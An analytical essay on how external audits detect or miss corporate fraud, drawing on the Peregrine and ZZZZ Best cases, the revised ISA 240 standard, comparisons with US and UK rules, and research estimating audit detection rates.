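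The other failures came from how the examinations were staffed and carried out, not from clever forgery. According to RCM's account of the review, a supervisor did not compare the first reply, which showed $7.1 million, with Peregrine's own records, which showed $218.65 million. Noticing that difference required no special training. A junior examiner then accepted the "corrected" form and assumed that the supervisor would deal with it. Eighteen of the 23 staff who examined Peregrine between 1995 and 2012 had come straight from college. *NFA Responds to Forex Magnates About BRG Report* (Finberg, 2013) quotes the review as also finding that some examiners did not know that only Wasendorf saw the original bank statements. Peregrine lost over $12 million between 2000 and 2011 while Wasendorf put more than $69 million into it, and the examiners did not fully investigate where he got the money.

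Peregrine is therefore a weaker example of an unavoidable miss than it first appears. The forgeries were good, but several routine steps would have exposed them, and one of those steps produced the true balance fourteen months before the fraud ended. Wasendorf seems to have had no knowing accomplice at the bank, so the case did not involve the hardest kind of concealment described in A12.

The examiners' credit for the electronic system is also open to dispute. RCM notes that the push came from banks, since Bank of America had written after 2008 that it would no longer accept paper confirmations. The association and CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, have since set up a system that receives daily balances from every bank holding customers' money and automatically compares them with the brokers' reports. To repeat Wasendorf's fraud, a broker would have to corrupt a bank's own records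 or data feed, which is much harder than renting a post office box.

### ZZZZ Best

ZZZZ Best was a carpet-cleaning company near Los Angeles that Barry Minkow started at 16. By 1987 it claimed to earn most of its money from restoring buildings after fires and floods, work that insurers paid for. The Los Angeles Times' *Minkow Is Convicted on All Charges* reports that prosecutors alleged he had persuaded investors that the restoration business brought in $43 million a year, and that he later admitted 90 percent of the jobs never existed. A formal admission at his trial described the business as "virtually entirely fictitious" and listed 26 fictional job sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Witness Says Minkow Stashed Money, Spent Freely as End Drew Near*.

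Unlike Wasendorf, who kept outsiders away from the evidence, Minkow recruited outsiders to supply it. Tom Padgett, an insurance appraiser, ran Interstate Appraisal Services, which supposedly gave ZZZZ Best its restoration contracts. When George Greenspan audited the 1986 accounts, he wrote to Padgett to confirm the contracts, and Padgett did so. Greenspan also reviewed scores of documents for payments to a supplier called Marbil Marketing. According to the accounting professor Paul Clikeman, Interstate and Marbil were both shell companies that Minkow's accomplices controlled. Greenspan gave a clean opinion on accounts in which nearly half the revenue was invented.

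Minkow then hired Ernst & Whinney, at the time one of the eight largest accounting firms. Its first tasks included a review of three months of accounts, which provides only limited assurance, with a full audit to follow. *ZZZZ Best*, a set of university course slides, reports that Minkow refused when the firm's staff asked to see the restoration sites. He later rented two sites in Sacramento, put up company signs, and paid a security guard to greet the visitors as people from ZZZZ Best.

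The case ended partly because of a tip. An accountant named Rothberg overheard conversations about falsified jobs in the spring of 1987 and took his suspicions to Ernst & Whinney, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accountant for ZZZZ Best Convicted of Fraud*. The firm resigned before completing the audit. The Los Angeles Times' *Ernst & Whinney quit as auditor to...* (1987) reported that the firm told the SEC it had heard allegations that a major contract did not exist and was worried about the company's controls. Minkow had said the month before that the company and the firm had no disagreements over accounting.

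Padgett's lie is about as close as a real case gets to the situation in paragraph A12. He replied to the auditor's own letter, appeared to be an independent businessman and, according to a prosecutor in the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best Appraiser Sentenced to 8 Years*, met bankers, lawyers and underwriters in person. The prosecutor doubted that Minkow could have got started without him. Greater care in sending the letter would not have changed Padgett's answer. If Greenspan had used every other check and still been deceived by Padgett's lie, ZZZZ Best would be a good example of a sound audit that missed a fraud.

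Greenspan did not use every other check. He never visited a site, and as Clikeman tells it, he thought his job was to verify that the company accounted properly for the restoration work and not that anybody had done it. I don't think that distinction survives much thought, because a company cannot account properly for income from work that nobody did. Nearly all his evidence also came from two companies he knew little about, one vouching for the revenue and the other for the costs. Neither was a building owner, an insurer or a city office that issues building permits, any of which could have told him that a job was imaginary. (Auditors have had to inspect a company's stock since the McKesson & Robbins scandal of 1938, but a repaired building is not stock.)

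Ernst & Whinney did better by asking for a visit, and its staff could hardly have known that the guard was acting. But Minkow chose the sites, which weakened the check. Suppose he had claimed 26 jobs and could dress up two buildings. Auditors who picked one job at random and drove there the same day would have had less than an 8 percent chance of finding a dressed-up building. With two weeks' notice, he could have dressed up whichever one they picked, so visiting without warning matters as much as choosing the site.

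### What a clean opinion rules out

Both cases are famous because the frauds were large and came to light, so they are a poor guide to how much assurance a clean opinion usually gives. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of companies have a material fraud in their accounts. Half of these frauds are crude, such as an invented invoice with no supporting evidence, and auditors miss 20 percent of them. The other half use good forgeries and a colluding outsider, and auditors miss 90 percent of those. Assume also that every honest company gets a clean opinion.

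In 10,000 audits, 9,800 companies are honest and all get clean opinions. Of the 100 crude frauds, 20 get through. Of the 100 forged ones, 90 get through. So there are 9,910 clean opinions, and 110 of them sit on top of a fraud:

chance of fraud after a clean opinion = 110 ÷ 9,910 ≈ 1.1%

This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The clean opinion cuts the chance of fraud from 2 percent to 1.1 percent. The chance of a crude fraud falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, but the chance of one hidden by forgery falls only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. About 82 percent of the remaining frauds (90 of 110) therefore involve forgery.

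A clean opinion therefore gives shareholders good evidence against carelessly concealed fraud but very little against fraud that is carefully concealed. This is easy to forget because the report is worded the same way in both cases.

Changing the assumptions shows where better auditing would help:

| Version | Missed frauds in 10,000 audits | Chance of fraud after a clean opinion | Share that is the forged kind |
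|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 110 | 1.1% | 82% |
| Auditors catch every crude fraud | 90 | 0.9% | 100% |
| Auditors miss 60% of forged frauds, down from 90% | 80 | 0.8% | 75% |
| Three quarters of frauds are the forged kind | 145 | 1.5% | 93% |

Catching every crude fraud would reduce the number of missed frauds by 20. Catching 40% of the frauds hidden by forgery would reduce it by 30, even though auditors would still miss most of them. An audit firm that judges itself by the frauds it finds would probably focus on the crude ones, because those are the ones it sees.

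A run of clean opinions is also less reassuring than it looks, because the years are not independent. If each year's audit independently had a 90 percent chance of missing the same forged fraud, the fraud would have only about a 12 percent chance of lasting 20 years. But a forger who has found a method that works can use it again on the same auditor, who now has a file full of matching documents from earlier years. If the same trick works every time, the twentieth clean opinion gives a reader no more information about forged fraud than the first did. Wasendorf kept his fraud going for about two decades.

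The assumption of no false alarms is unrealistic. If auditors wrongly refused a clean opinion to 1 percent of honest companies, the chance of fraud after a clean opinion would stay at about 1.1 percent. But auditors would accuse 98 honest companies along with 90 fraudulent ones, so slightly more than half of their accusations would be wrong. The risk of a false accusation is one reason auditors hesitate over odd evidence. The AICPA's 1997 standard warns that companies lose documents for innocent reasons, ledgers fail to balance because of mistakes, and people who report fraud can be wrong or malicious.

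All the numbers here are assumptions. The 90 percent figure matters most and is the hardest to measure, because nobody can count the well-hidden frauds that were never discovered.

### Documents made with AI

Wasendorf needed some skill with Photoshop, but anyone can now use an image generator to make a receipt from a particular restaurant in seconds, complete with creases and a coffee stain. Frauds that would once have been crude may now come with convincing forged documents.

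There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 that this has reached company audits. City AM's *AI-enhanced deception*, a report based on interviews with British accountants, cites a study by SAP Concur, which sells expense-claim software. Google searches for "AI receipts" rose 340 percent between September and November 2025, and the report links this to a sharp increase in fraudulent expense claims. But searches reflect curiosity at least as much as fraud, and some people were presumably looking for ways to spot fakes. SAP Concur also benefits if employers worry about fraud. Most expense claims are too small to make a company's accounts materially wrong.

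The accountants were fairly calm. James Polson, a Deloitte partner, said that AI was "no doubt heightening" the risk of falsified evidence, but he gave no cases. Rakesh Shaunak, who runs the audit firm MHA, said the firm had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data. He had, however, noticed finance teams using AI to draft explanations and papers on how to treat an item in the accounts. That is a different problem, because a fluent explanation may hide that nobody at the company has thought the question through.

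MHA's experience is only weak reassurance. Auditors would not notice the best forgeries, so a firm could truthfully report no increase while receiving more of them every year. Auditors must investigate a document if something makes them doubt that it is genuine, but a better forgery is less likely to raise that doubt.

The last row of the table roughly shows what AI could do in the made-up population. If half of the crude frauds became the forged kind, the chance of fraud after a clean opinion would rise from 1.1 to about 1.5 percent. I would treat this as an upper estimate. The forged kind had a 90 percent miss rate partly because somebody outside the company was lying, and software that forges a perfect bank statement doesn't provide an accomplice at the bank. Without one, an auditor who gets the balance directly from the bank would not be misled by the client's forged statement.

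Many invoices, contracts and delivery notes are harder to verify because no bank can confirm them. For these, Esther Mallowah of the ICAEW, the English accountancy institute, told City AM that auditors may need to be present when the client produces key evidence. For a bank balance, that could mean watching a clerk log in to the bank's website. A printout would not be enough, because Wasendorf also forged printouts of the bank's online balance reports. The auditor should also wait until the day to choose which account to look at, because Minkow, given notice, was able to pass off two buildings as restoration jobs.

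## What auditors must still do to look for fraud

The IAASB's ISA 240 (Revised) requires auditors to take certain steps to look for fraud in every audit, even when the managers seem honest. Each step can expose some kinds of concealment but will miss others.

### Working out where fraud could happen

The partner in charge of the audit and the other key team members first meet to discuss how somebody could falsify the company's accounts and hide it, who has a motive, and how employees or outsiders could steal from the company. The IAASB suggests using "what-if" scenarios. For example, a team auditing the company with the $20 million bank account might ask how the finance director could invent $15 million of cash, and realise that he supplies all the bank statements himself.

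A meeting lets people who each know some of the facts learn the rest, though it cannot expose a fraud on its own because it produces no evidence. Some of the examiners at Peregrine did not know that only Wasendorf saw the original bank statements, and they could have learned this in such a meeting. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), a staff paper on the reasons for the revised standard, explains that the board considered a rule about further meetings later in the audit but decided against it because auditors might think that several meetings were compulsory.

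Auditors must then ask managers, the board and any internal auditors (employees who check the company's own controls) what they know about fraud, including allegations. The IAASB accepts that questioning managers can help detect fraud by employees but is unlikely to reveal fraud by managers. It suggests also asking staff outside the finance department, in-house lawyers and the people who process unusual transactions. When answers conflict, the auditor has to find out why. If the sales director says that customers cannot return goods, but warehouse staff are clearing space for returns in January, the company may have a side agreement that nobody has mentioned. However, people who commit fraud together can agree on a story in advance, and the colleagues of someone who acts alone may know nothing about it.

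Managers also have to state in writing that they have told the auditor about any fraud they know of. A dishonest manager may sign this statement too, so the IAASB does not let auditors treat it as sufficient evidence.

Under the revised standard, if a company has a hotline or another way to report fraud, the auditor must now learn how it works and how managers deal with the allegations. The duty applies only where a hotline or similar channel exists because, according to the IAASB, some people who commented on the draft worried that auditors would treat the lack of one as a flaw at every company. Auditors may also read the file of tips, which is one of the better ways to uncover collusion because a scheme with many helpers has many possible informants. But a hotline is little use against a fraud that only one person knows about, and the file may be incomplete if the finance director runs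 the hotline.

Throughout this work, auditors look for fraud risk factors, which are signs that someone has a motive or opportunity for fraud, or an attitude that would let them justify it. Examples include bonuses tied to profit, a loan that the bank can recall if profit falls, and a chief executive whom nobody can overrule. Peregrine had several, including a sole owner who kept putting money into a loss-making business. Risk factors are not evidence of fraud, since most managers with profit targets are honest. Auditors can often see motive and opportunity but seldom attitude, so a respected manager with secret gambling debts might show no warning signs.

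Auditors must treat every fraud risk they identify as a "significant risk". They must examine the controls meant to deal with it and obtain more persuasive evidence, for example from outsiders instead of the company's own files. They do none of this extra work for risks they fail to identify, so the IAASB requires them to start by assuming that there are risks of false revenue and of management overriding controls.

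Managers can inflate revenue by inventing sales or by recording January's sales in December. The auditor must assume that revenue is at risk of fraud and decide which kinds are most exposed. The auditor may drop this assumption only in limited circumstances, such as when the company is a landlord with one property and one tenant. One useful test is to compare sales with what the company could have produced. A factory that can make 50,000 machines a year and began the year with none in stock cannot have sold 58,000 that year. The auditor can also write to customers to ask about the amount owed, delivery dates, rights to return goods and side agreements. This works well when the customer is honest, but a customer taking part in the scheme can lie, as Padgett did for ZZZZ Best.

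People who commented on the draft complained that some auditors look only at manual ledger entries and at sales recorded in the wrong year. The IAASB replied that the rule is already clear and that the problem is how auditors apply it. The complaint matters because a company that invents customers all year, through its normal sales system, could pass both checks.

### Tests that every audit must include

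Auditors must treat management override as a risk at every company, even if they think it unlikely. They always have to test journal entries, review estimates for bias and examine unusual transactions. Because these tests are compulsory, they work somewhat like the binding commitment in the inspection game.

A journal entry is a record that changes the balances in the ledger. Suppose a company makes 400,000 entries in a year and the finance director uses 12 of them to invent sales. An auditor who tests 50 entries at random has only about a 0.15 percent chance of picking one of the 12. The IAASB therefore requires auditors to select entries from the end of the period, when managers often make false ones, and singles out manual entries with little explanation. If 300 entries fit that description and include 9 of the false ones, testing 50 of the 300 gives about an 81 percent chance of picking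 at least one. The auditor still has to recognise it as false, which is harder if the director has forged an invoice to support it.

A finance director who knows how the filter works can avoid it by spreading fraudulent entries over the year, posting them under a junior employee's name and describing them as routine. Auditors must consider whether to test entries from the whole year, and they must ask accounting staff about unusual requests, but neither step is certain to uncover the fraud.

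He could also leave the 12 entries out of the file he gives the auditor, so auditors must obtain evidence that the file is complete. They can add every entry to the opening balances and check whether the total matches the closing balances. If $2 million of invented sales is missing from the file, the total will be $2 million short. Managers sometimes adjust the final accounts without changing the ledger, so auditors must test those adjustments as well.

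Auditors review estimates by comparing last year's forecasts with what happened. If the carmaker in the earlier example set aside $30 million for warranty repairs that cost $41 million, its managers were too optimistic. One shortfall proves little, because repairs are hard to predict. But if the errors in six estimates were unrelated, and each was equally likely to go in either direction, the chance that all six would overstate profit would be 1 in 64. A recession, however, could make managers wrong about all six at once. The review is better at exposing repeated bias than a single lie, and it doesn't help with costs that nobody will know for decades, such as cleaning up a polluted site.

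The auditor asks whether unusual transactions make business sense. Suppose a company sells an empty warehouse to an unknown firm on 30 December and records a profit of $8 million. The auditor needs to know who owns the buyer, why it wanted the building and where the money came from. If the company secretly lent the buyer the money, the profit may be fictitious. Warning signs include deals that are needlessly complicated or that managers never discussed with the board. The test can expose a fraud even when the paperwork is in order. However, a manager can disguise an odd deal by splitting it into several ordinary ones, or hide it from the auditor.

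The IAASB treats these tests as a minimum, and auditors must decide whether the risk of override calls for more.

### Making the work harder to predict

Employees who have been through several audits know what the auditor usually checks. The IAASB therefore requires auditors to do some unpredictable work, such as testing a small account they normally ignore or visiting a site without warning.

Suppose an auditor always counts the stock at the five largest of a company's 40 warehouses. A manager who wants to invent stock will use the other 35. If the auditor also visits two of those 35 unannounced, the chance of visiting a warehouse with an inflated count is about 6 percent if the manager inflated one and about 50 percent if the manager inflated ten. Surprise visits are therefore much more useful against large frauds than small ones. However, the IAASB leaves the amount of unpredictability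 to the auditor's judgement, so an auditor could make a token change each year and claim to have complied with the rule.

Auditors must also avoid designing tests that favour the managers' account. An auditor who doubts that a customer exists should not be satisfied with a contract from the company's own files, because the same person may have invented both. Writing to the customer or bank is often better, if the auditor controls the letter. Under the IAASB's guidance, a manager's unreasonable refusal to allow such a letter may be a fraud risk factor. Auditors should also be wary of replies that come from unfamiliar email addresses or contain unusual disclaimers. In one of the IAASB's examples, a bank told an auditor that an offshore subsidiary's account did not exist, and the company had overstated its cash.

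Near the end of the audit, the auditor looks at the accounts as a whole for patterns that earlier tests missed, such as a burst of income in the last weeks of the year or profits that rise while cash does not. The auditor must then decide whether the original view of the fraud risks still holds and whether the evidence is good enough. The IAASB initially left out this final evaluation because other standards already contain general ones, but added it after some respondents argued that fraud needed its own. It should help when the warning signs are scattered among different members of the team, as they were at Peregrine. But the evaluation uses only evidence the team already has, so it would not expose a set of forged documents that are consistent with each other.

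### When the auditor suspects fraud

An auditor who suspects fraud must find out enough to judge how it affects the audit. This includes questioning managers, ordinarily at least one level above the people who seem to be involved, according to the IAASB. If the company is investigating, the auditor also assesses the quality of its investigation. Companies with busy hotlines may receive many baseless complaints, so the revised standard lets auditors stop at this point if a matter is "clearly inconsequential".

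For anything more serious, the partner has to decide whether to reassess the risks, do more tests and look again at earlier years. The IAASB warns that a fraud is unlikely to be an isolated event, so if the auditor finds a misstatement due to fraud, the evidence already collected also comes into question. If the finance director forged one invoice, for example, the auditor can no longer rely on his explanation of the warranty estimate or on the bank statements he supplied, even if those looked fine a month earlier.

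The auditor tells managers about suspected fraud, and tells the board if managers are involved. Some laws forbid this, for example when it could alert a suspected money launderer. The auditor must also check whether the law requires reporting the suspicion to an outside authority. If the accounts are materially wrong and managers will not correct them, the auditor modifies the opinion. In exceptional cases, such as when a company refuses to act on a fraud, the auditor may resign if the law allows it.

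These steps work best when the suspect has an honest superior. If the suspect is the chief executive, the auditor needs an independent board. If the chief executive also owns the company and has no board, nobody inside it can act on the auditor's warning, and the IAASB's guidance then suggests consulting a lawyer.

### The dispute over forged documents

The old ISA 240 allowed auditors to accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The IAASB removed this sentence from its draft in February 2024, and its staff paper describes "significantly divergent views" among commenters.

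Accounting firms and professional bodies generally wanted the sentence restored. They called the idea foundational and feared that removing it, together with the new guidance on authenticity, would look like a wider duty to check documents. Audit regulators generally supported the removal and wanted the board to also delete the idea from ISA 200, the standard on the overall aims of an audit.

The firms had a point about cost. If a company has 200,000 invoices and each takes ten minutes to authenticate, the job would take more than 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working for a year. But auditors don't need to treat an $80 invoice and a bank statement for $20 million the same way. The old sentence gave auditors the same permission for both, which seems hard to defend when checking the bank statement might take one letter.

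The board kept the sentence out of ISA 240 but did not give auditors a general duty to look for forgeries. Auditors must investigate if something makes them believe that a document may not be authentic or that somebody has secretly changed its terms. The IAASB lists possible signs, such as duplicate serial numbers, changed fonts, unexpected logos, and electronic files edited after their supposed completion date. Auditors do not have to carry out procedures specifically designed to find these signs. To investigate a suspicious document, they might contact the third party, hire an expert or use software that tests documents.

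The firms therefore kept most of what they wanted. After the change, an auditor who notices nothing odd can still accept a document, but can no longer point to a sentence in ISA 240 that gives permission. This might matter to an inspector or a court, but there is no experience yet to show whether it will.

The IAASB left the wording in ISA 200 to a separate project on audit evidence. The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), which supervises the IAASB's work, lists the auditor's role in authenticating documents among its issues for that project. On 5 August 2026, the IAASB (2026) published proposals to revise three standards, including ISA 500 on audit evidence.

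*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the proposed changes. The IAASB would remove the wording about accepting documents as genuine from ISA 200, as regulators had asked. Auditors would have to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, not just consider it, and they would need evidence of its reliability. Authenticity would be one of five attributes of reliability, alongside accuracy, completeness, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would decide which attributes matter for a particular test, and would not have to consider the authenticity of every document.

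This would improve on the 2025 rule because the auditor's work would no longer depend on noticing something odd. An auditor who relied on the finance director's copy of a $20 million bank statement would have to evaluate its source even if it looked perfect, and could hardly argue that authenticity was unimportant. The rule would still have the weakness of relying on the auditor's judgement, since an auditor who expects no fraud may decide that authenticity does not matter.

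Another proposal could make some frauds easier to hide. Auditors must currently carry out substantive procedures, which test the figures themselves, on every material balance. The AUASB reports that the IAASB would drop this requirement, so auditors could sometimes test only the company's controls. This would not apply to significant risks, which include every fraud risk the auditors have identified. But the change could help a manager who puts false figures in an account that seems safe, particularly if he can override the controls that the auditors test.

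According to the IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the board is taking comments until 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards. They would apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, so for a company with a January–December year, they would probably first apply to the audit of its 2030 accounts.

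### How the American and British rules compare

The basic steps are nearly the same everywhere. In the United States and Britain, too, auditors must hold a team discussion, presume a fraud risk in revenue, treat management override of controls as a risk in every audit, carry out the three tests for it and make some of their work unpredictable. The PCAOB spreads these requirements over several standards, so AS 2401 alone does not list everything the auditor of a US listed company must do.

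The rules differ more on documents and on tips:

| Rule | Is the document genuine? | Tips about fraud |
|---|---|---|
| ISA 240, before revision | Auditor may accept it unless there is reason not to | Auditor asks about alleged fraud |
| ISA 240 (Revised) | No stated permission to accept it; auditor investigates signs of forgery | Auditor must also understand any whistleblower programme |
| AU-C 240 (AICPA) | Auditor may accept it unless there is reason not to | Auditor asks about alleged fraud |
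| AS 2401 and related PCAOB standards | Auditor need not be an expert, but must do more work if there are signs of forgery | Auditor must ask managers and the audit committee about tips |

The AICPA's SAS No. 151 will replace the current rules for private American companies, and the FRC's revised standard will replace those for British companies. Both are based on the new international standard. British auditors already have to explain in their reports how far the audit was capable of detecting irregularities, including fraud.

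The PCAOB is stricter than the IAASB about cash. Auditors following its standards must confirm money held at a bank or look directly at records kept by the bank or another outside source. In its fraud standard, the IAASB says only that confirmations may be useful, which leaves an auditor more room to accept a bank statement supplied by the client. For the $20 million account, the PCAOB's rule is better because it does not rely on the finance director's copy of the statement. The IAASB plans to revise its standard on confirmations, with a target of early 2028.

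### How an audit differs from a forensic investigation

A forensic investigation usually starts with a suspicion and follows a particular trail. The investigators try to establish who did what, and often collect evidence for use in court. An auditor examines the accounts as a whole to judge whether they are materially wrong. Suppose a company has recorded $2 million of invented sales. The auditor needs the company to correct the figure and has to consider who was involved, because that affects how far to trust the other evidence. A forensic accountant would go on to recover deleted emails, find out who gave the order, trace whose bonus depended on it, and search earlier years for amounts too small to affect the audit.

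The IAASB rejected calls to require a "suspicious mindset" and declined to use words such as "challenge" and "question" because it did not want to blur the line between an audit and a forensic audit. It also refused to list auditors' lack of power to seize documents or interrogate people among the stated limits of an audit. The board reasoned that people generally understand this already and that mentioning it could make the auditor's duties less clear.

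The partner must decide whether the audit team has the specialised skills it needs. The IAASB suggests that forensic experts could help to interview managers, test documents and look for patterns in the ledger. For example, they could join an audit when a senior manager is under investigation and examine only the accounts that the manager could have falsified. Using them on every account at every company would cost far more, and most of the extra cost would fall on companies with no fraud.

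Forensic accountants hired by a company have no police powers either, so they depend on the company for access. A board that suspects its finance director can hand over his laptop and order his staff to cooperate. At Peregrine, the suspect was both chief executive and sole owner, so only an outside authority could have forced him to open the records.

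## How often audits find fraud

Researchers cannot count undetected frauds, so they usually study detected ones to find out who noticed them first. A few have also tried to estimate how many frauds go undetected.

### Who notices a fraud first

The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds reported by investigators in 143 countries and territories, all committed by people against the organisations they worked for. The survey ran from July to September 2025 and asked each investigator about the largest case they had completed since January 2024.

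External auditors were the first to detect about 2 percent of these frauds. Tips exposed 43 percent, internal auditors 15 percent, and managers reviewing their own departments 13 percent. People found fraud by accident about twice as often as external auditors found it. Most of the victims had external audits of their accounts, including 74 percent of those in the United States and Canada and 88 percent of those in sub-Saharan Africa.

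The 2 percent looks less damning given the kinds of fraud involved. According to ACFE, 90 percent of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets and only 6 percent involved false reporting. The median loss was $104,000, about a fiftieth of the $5 million materiality threshold in the earlier example of a company with $100 million of profit. Three quarters of the false-reporting cases involved misstatements of less than about $4.8 million, which is also below that threshold. A third of the frauds ended within six months, so many of those probably began and ended between one annual audit and the next.

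The frauds that external auditors did find were larger and had lasted longer than most. Their median duration was 18 months, compared with 12 for frauds exposed by tips. ACFE's detailed table gives a median loss of $334,000 for the auditors' cases and $138,000 for those exposed by tips, although a chart in the same report has somewhat different figures. This pattern is roughly what one would expect, since auditors look for material misstatements.

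The survey is not a random sample of frauds. About 22 percent of the respondents were internal auditors and only 2 percent were external auditors, and people mostly know about the cases that their own colleagues found. This may partly explain why internal audit ranks ahead of external audit. The lead of tips is harder to dismiss, since tips have ranked first in every edition since 1996. That lead supports the IAASB's new rule that auditors must learn how a company's hotline works.

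The best-known evidence on large companies comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. The study started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004 and kept only those against US companies with more than $750 million of assets. It also excluded cases that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, since companies often pay small sums to end a weak lawsuit. This left 216 alleged frauds. The companies nearly always settled without admitting anything, so some of the cases may have been negligence or honest mistakes.

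The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had started the chain of events that exposed it. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal and not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. In 64 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152:

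| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Auditors exposed about 16 of the 216 alleged frauds, or 7 percent. In a later paper, the same researchers also credited auditors when they qualified their opinion and the company or an analyst then revealed the problem. By that count, auditors exposed or helped expose at least 44 of the cases, or 20 percent.

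Some of the other cases had little to do with accounting. Shareholders of the auction house Sotheby's sued because it had not disclosed that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. About 35 percent of the cases were of this kind, where a company hid some other breach of the law. If auditors exposed none of these, they helped expose about 31 percent of the rest.

Dyck and colleagues also found that the auditors' share rose from 6 percent to 24 percent after the AICPA approved its new fraud standard in October 2002. They attribute the rise to the standard, but at about the same time the Enron and WorldCom scandals had frightened the profession and hundreds of companies had been forced to hire a new auditor.

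Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way and 5 percent of auditors at large companies generally. When a whistleblowing auditor and a client parted, the client ended the relationship in nine out of ten cases. The study found no significant evidence that these auditors won enough new business to make up for the loss.

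In the inspection game, an auditor who found a fraud paid only for the test. Suppose exposing a client's fraud also costs the auditor 10 units in lost fees. Extended testing is then worthwhile only if at least 2.5 percent of managers commit fraud, up from 2 percent, so the fraud rate in the game rises to 2.5 percent.

### Why these shares are not detection rates

A detection rate would be the number of material frauds that auditors found, divided by the number that existed at the companies they audited. The studies above divide instead by the number of frauds that came to light, and they also miss many of the auditors' successes. If an auditor finds invented sales in February and the company removes them before it publishes its accounts in March, there may be no lawsuit or fraud investigation to reveal the fraud.

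Two made-up populations of 200 material frauds show how little the published share reveals:

| | Auditors do well | Auditors do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor finds it and the company corrects it quietly | 70 | 0 |
| Auditor finds it and it becomes public | 10 | 10 |
| Auditor misses it and somebody else exposes it | 40 | 40 |
| Auditor misses it and nobody ever exposes it | 80 | 150 |
| **Auditors' share of frauds that became public** | **20%** | **20%** |
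| **Auditors' actual detection rate** | **40%** | **5%** |

News reports would show 50 frauds in each population, 10 of them exposed by auditors. Neither column includes frauds that managers never attempted because they expected an auditor to catch them. Deterring such frauds may be the most valuable thing audits do, and counting exposed frauds cannot measure it.

### The Arthur Andersen estimate

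Getting closer to a detection rate requires estimating the bottom rows of the table. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) does this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of large US listed companies. When Enron's accounts turned out to be false in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers were also searching these companies for similar frauds.

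The method compares former Andersen clients with everyone else. For any group of companies:

share caught = share committing fraud × chance that a fraud is caught

Only the left side is visible. But the equation holds for both groups, so one can divide the equation for other companies by the equation for Andersen's clients. If companies in both groups were equally likely to commit fraud, that term cancels:

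share caught at other companies ÷ share caught at Andersen clients = chance of being caught at other companies ÷ chance of being caught at Andersen clients

If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the last term is 1 and the ratio on the left is the chance that normal scrutiny catches a fraud.

The researchers counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because the frauds had already started, the new scrutiny could not have deterred them. The sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million of assets.

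The arithmetic is simplest for frauds that auditors exposed or helped to expose. There were 21 of these, and the published ratio implies that 7 were at Andersen clients and 14 at the others. That is 2.0 percent of Andersen clients and 0.58 percent of other companies, so normal scrutiny caught about 29 percent as many. With one fewer case at the Andersen clients, the answer would have been 34 percent, so this figure rests on very little data. The researchers repeated the calculation for three broader kinds of misconduct:

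| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share caught by normal scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor exposed or helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting or auditing | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is that 33 percent of frauds are detected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent, so about two in three stay hidden. The estimate combines the top two rows, where new auditors were most likely to find any existing fraud.

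They then used this to estimate how common fraud is. In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing an alleged fraud that later led to a lawsuit. Dividing by 0.33 gives their estimate of 10 percent. But the table has a separate figure for shareholder lawsuits, 47 percent, and dividing by that gives only 7 percent. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), an earlier draft, estimated that a quarter of fraud was detected and that one in seven companies engaged in it. For severe misreporting that auditors could detect, the 2023 figure is about 2.5 percent of large companies a year, close to the 2 percent assumed in the earlier calculation of what a clean opinion rules out.

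### How far to trust the estimate

The 33 percent estimate could be too low if Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud than other companies. If they were 50 percent more likely to commit fraud, the share caught by normal scrutiny would be 50 percent. Dyck and colleagues checked this on accounts from 1998 to 2000 using eight measures, and Andersen's clients did not look significantly more suspicious on any of them.

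Four of the eight measures, however, count misconduct that somebody caught. If Andersen was lax, its clients might have committed more fraud but been caught less often, and the two effects could cancel out. The other four avoid this problem because they use models that flag suspicious patterns in the accounts themselves, such as sales that customers are slow to pay for. These models are far from perfect, but they weaken the objection.

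The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients is almost certainly false. By one estimate, about a quarter of the clients that changed firms kept the same audit partner, who had moved to the new firm. If scrutiny exposed only 80 percent of the frauds, the share caught in normal times would fall from 33 percent to about 26 percent. Companies with other auditors also faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron, which again makes normal detection look better than it is. The researchers therefore describe their figure as an upper limit on detection, though this holds only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than others.

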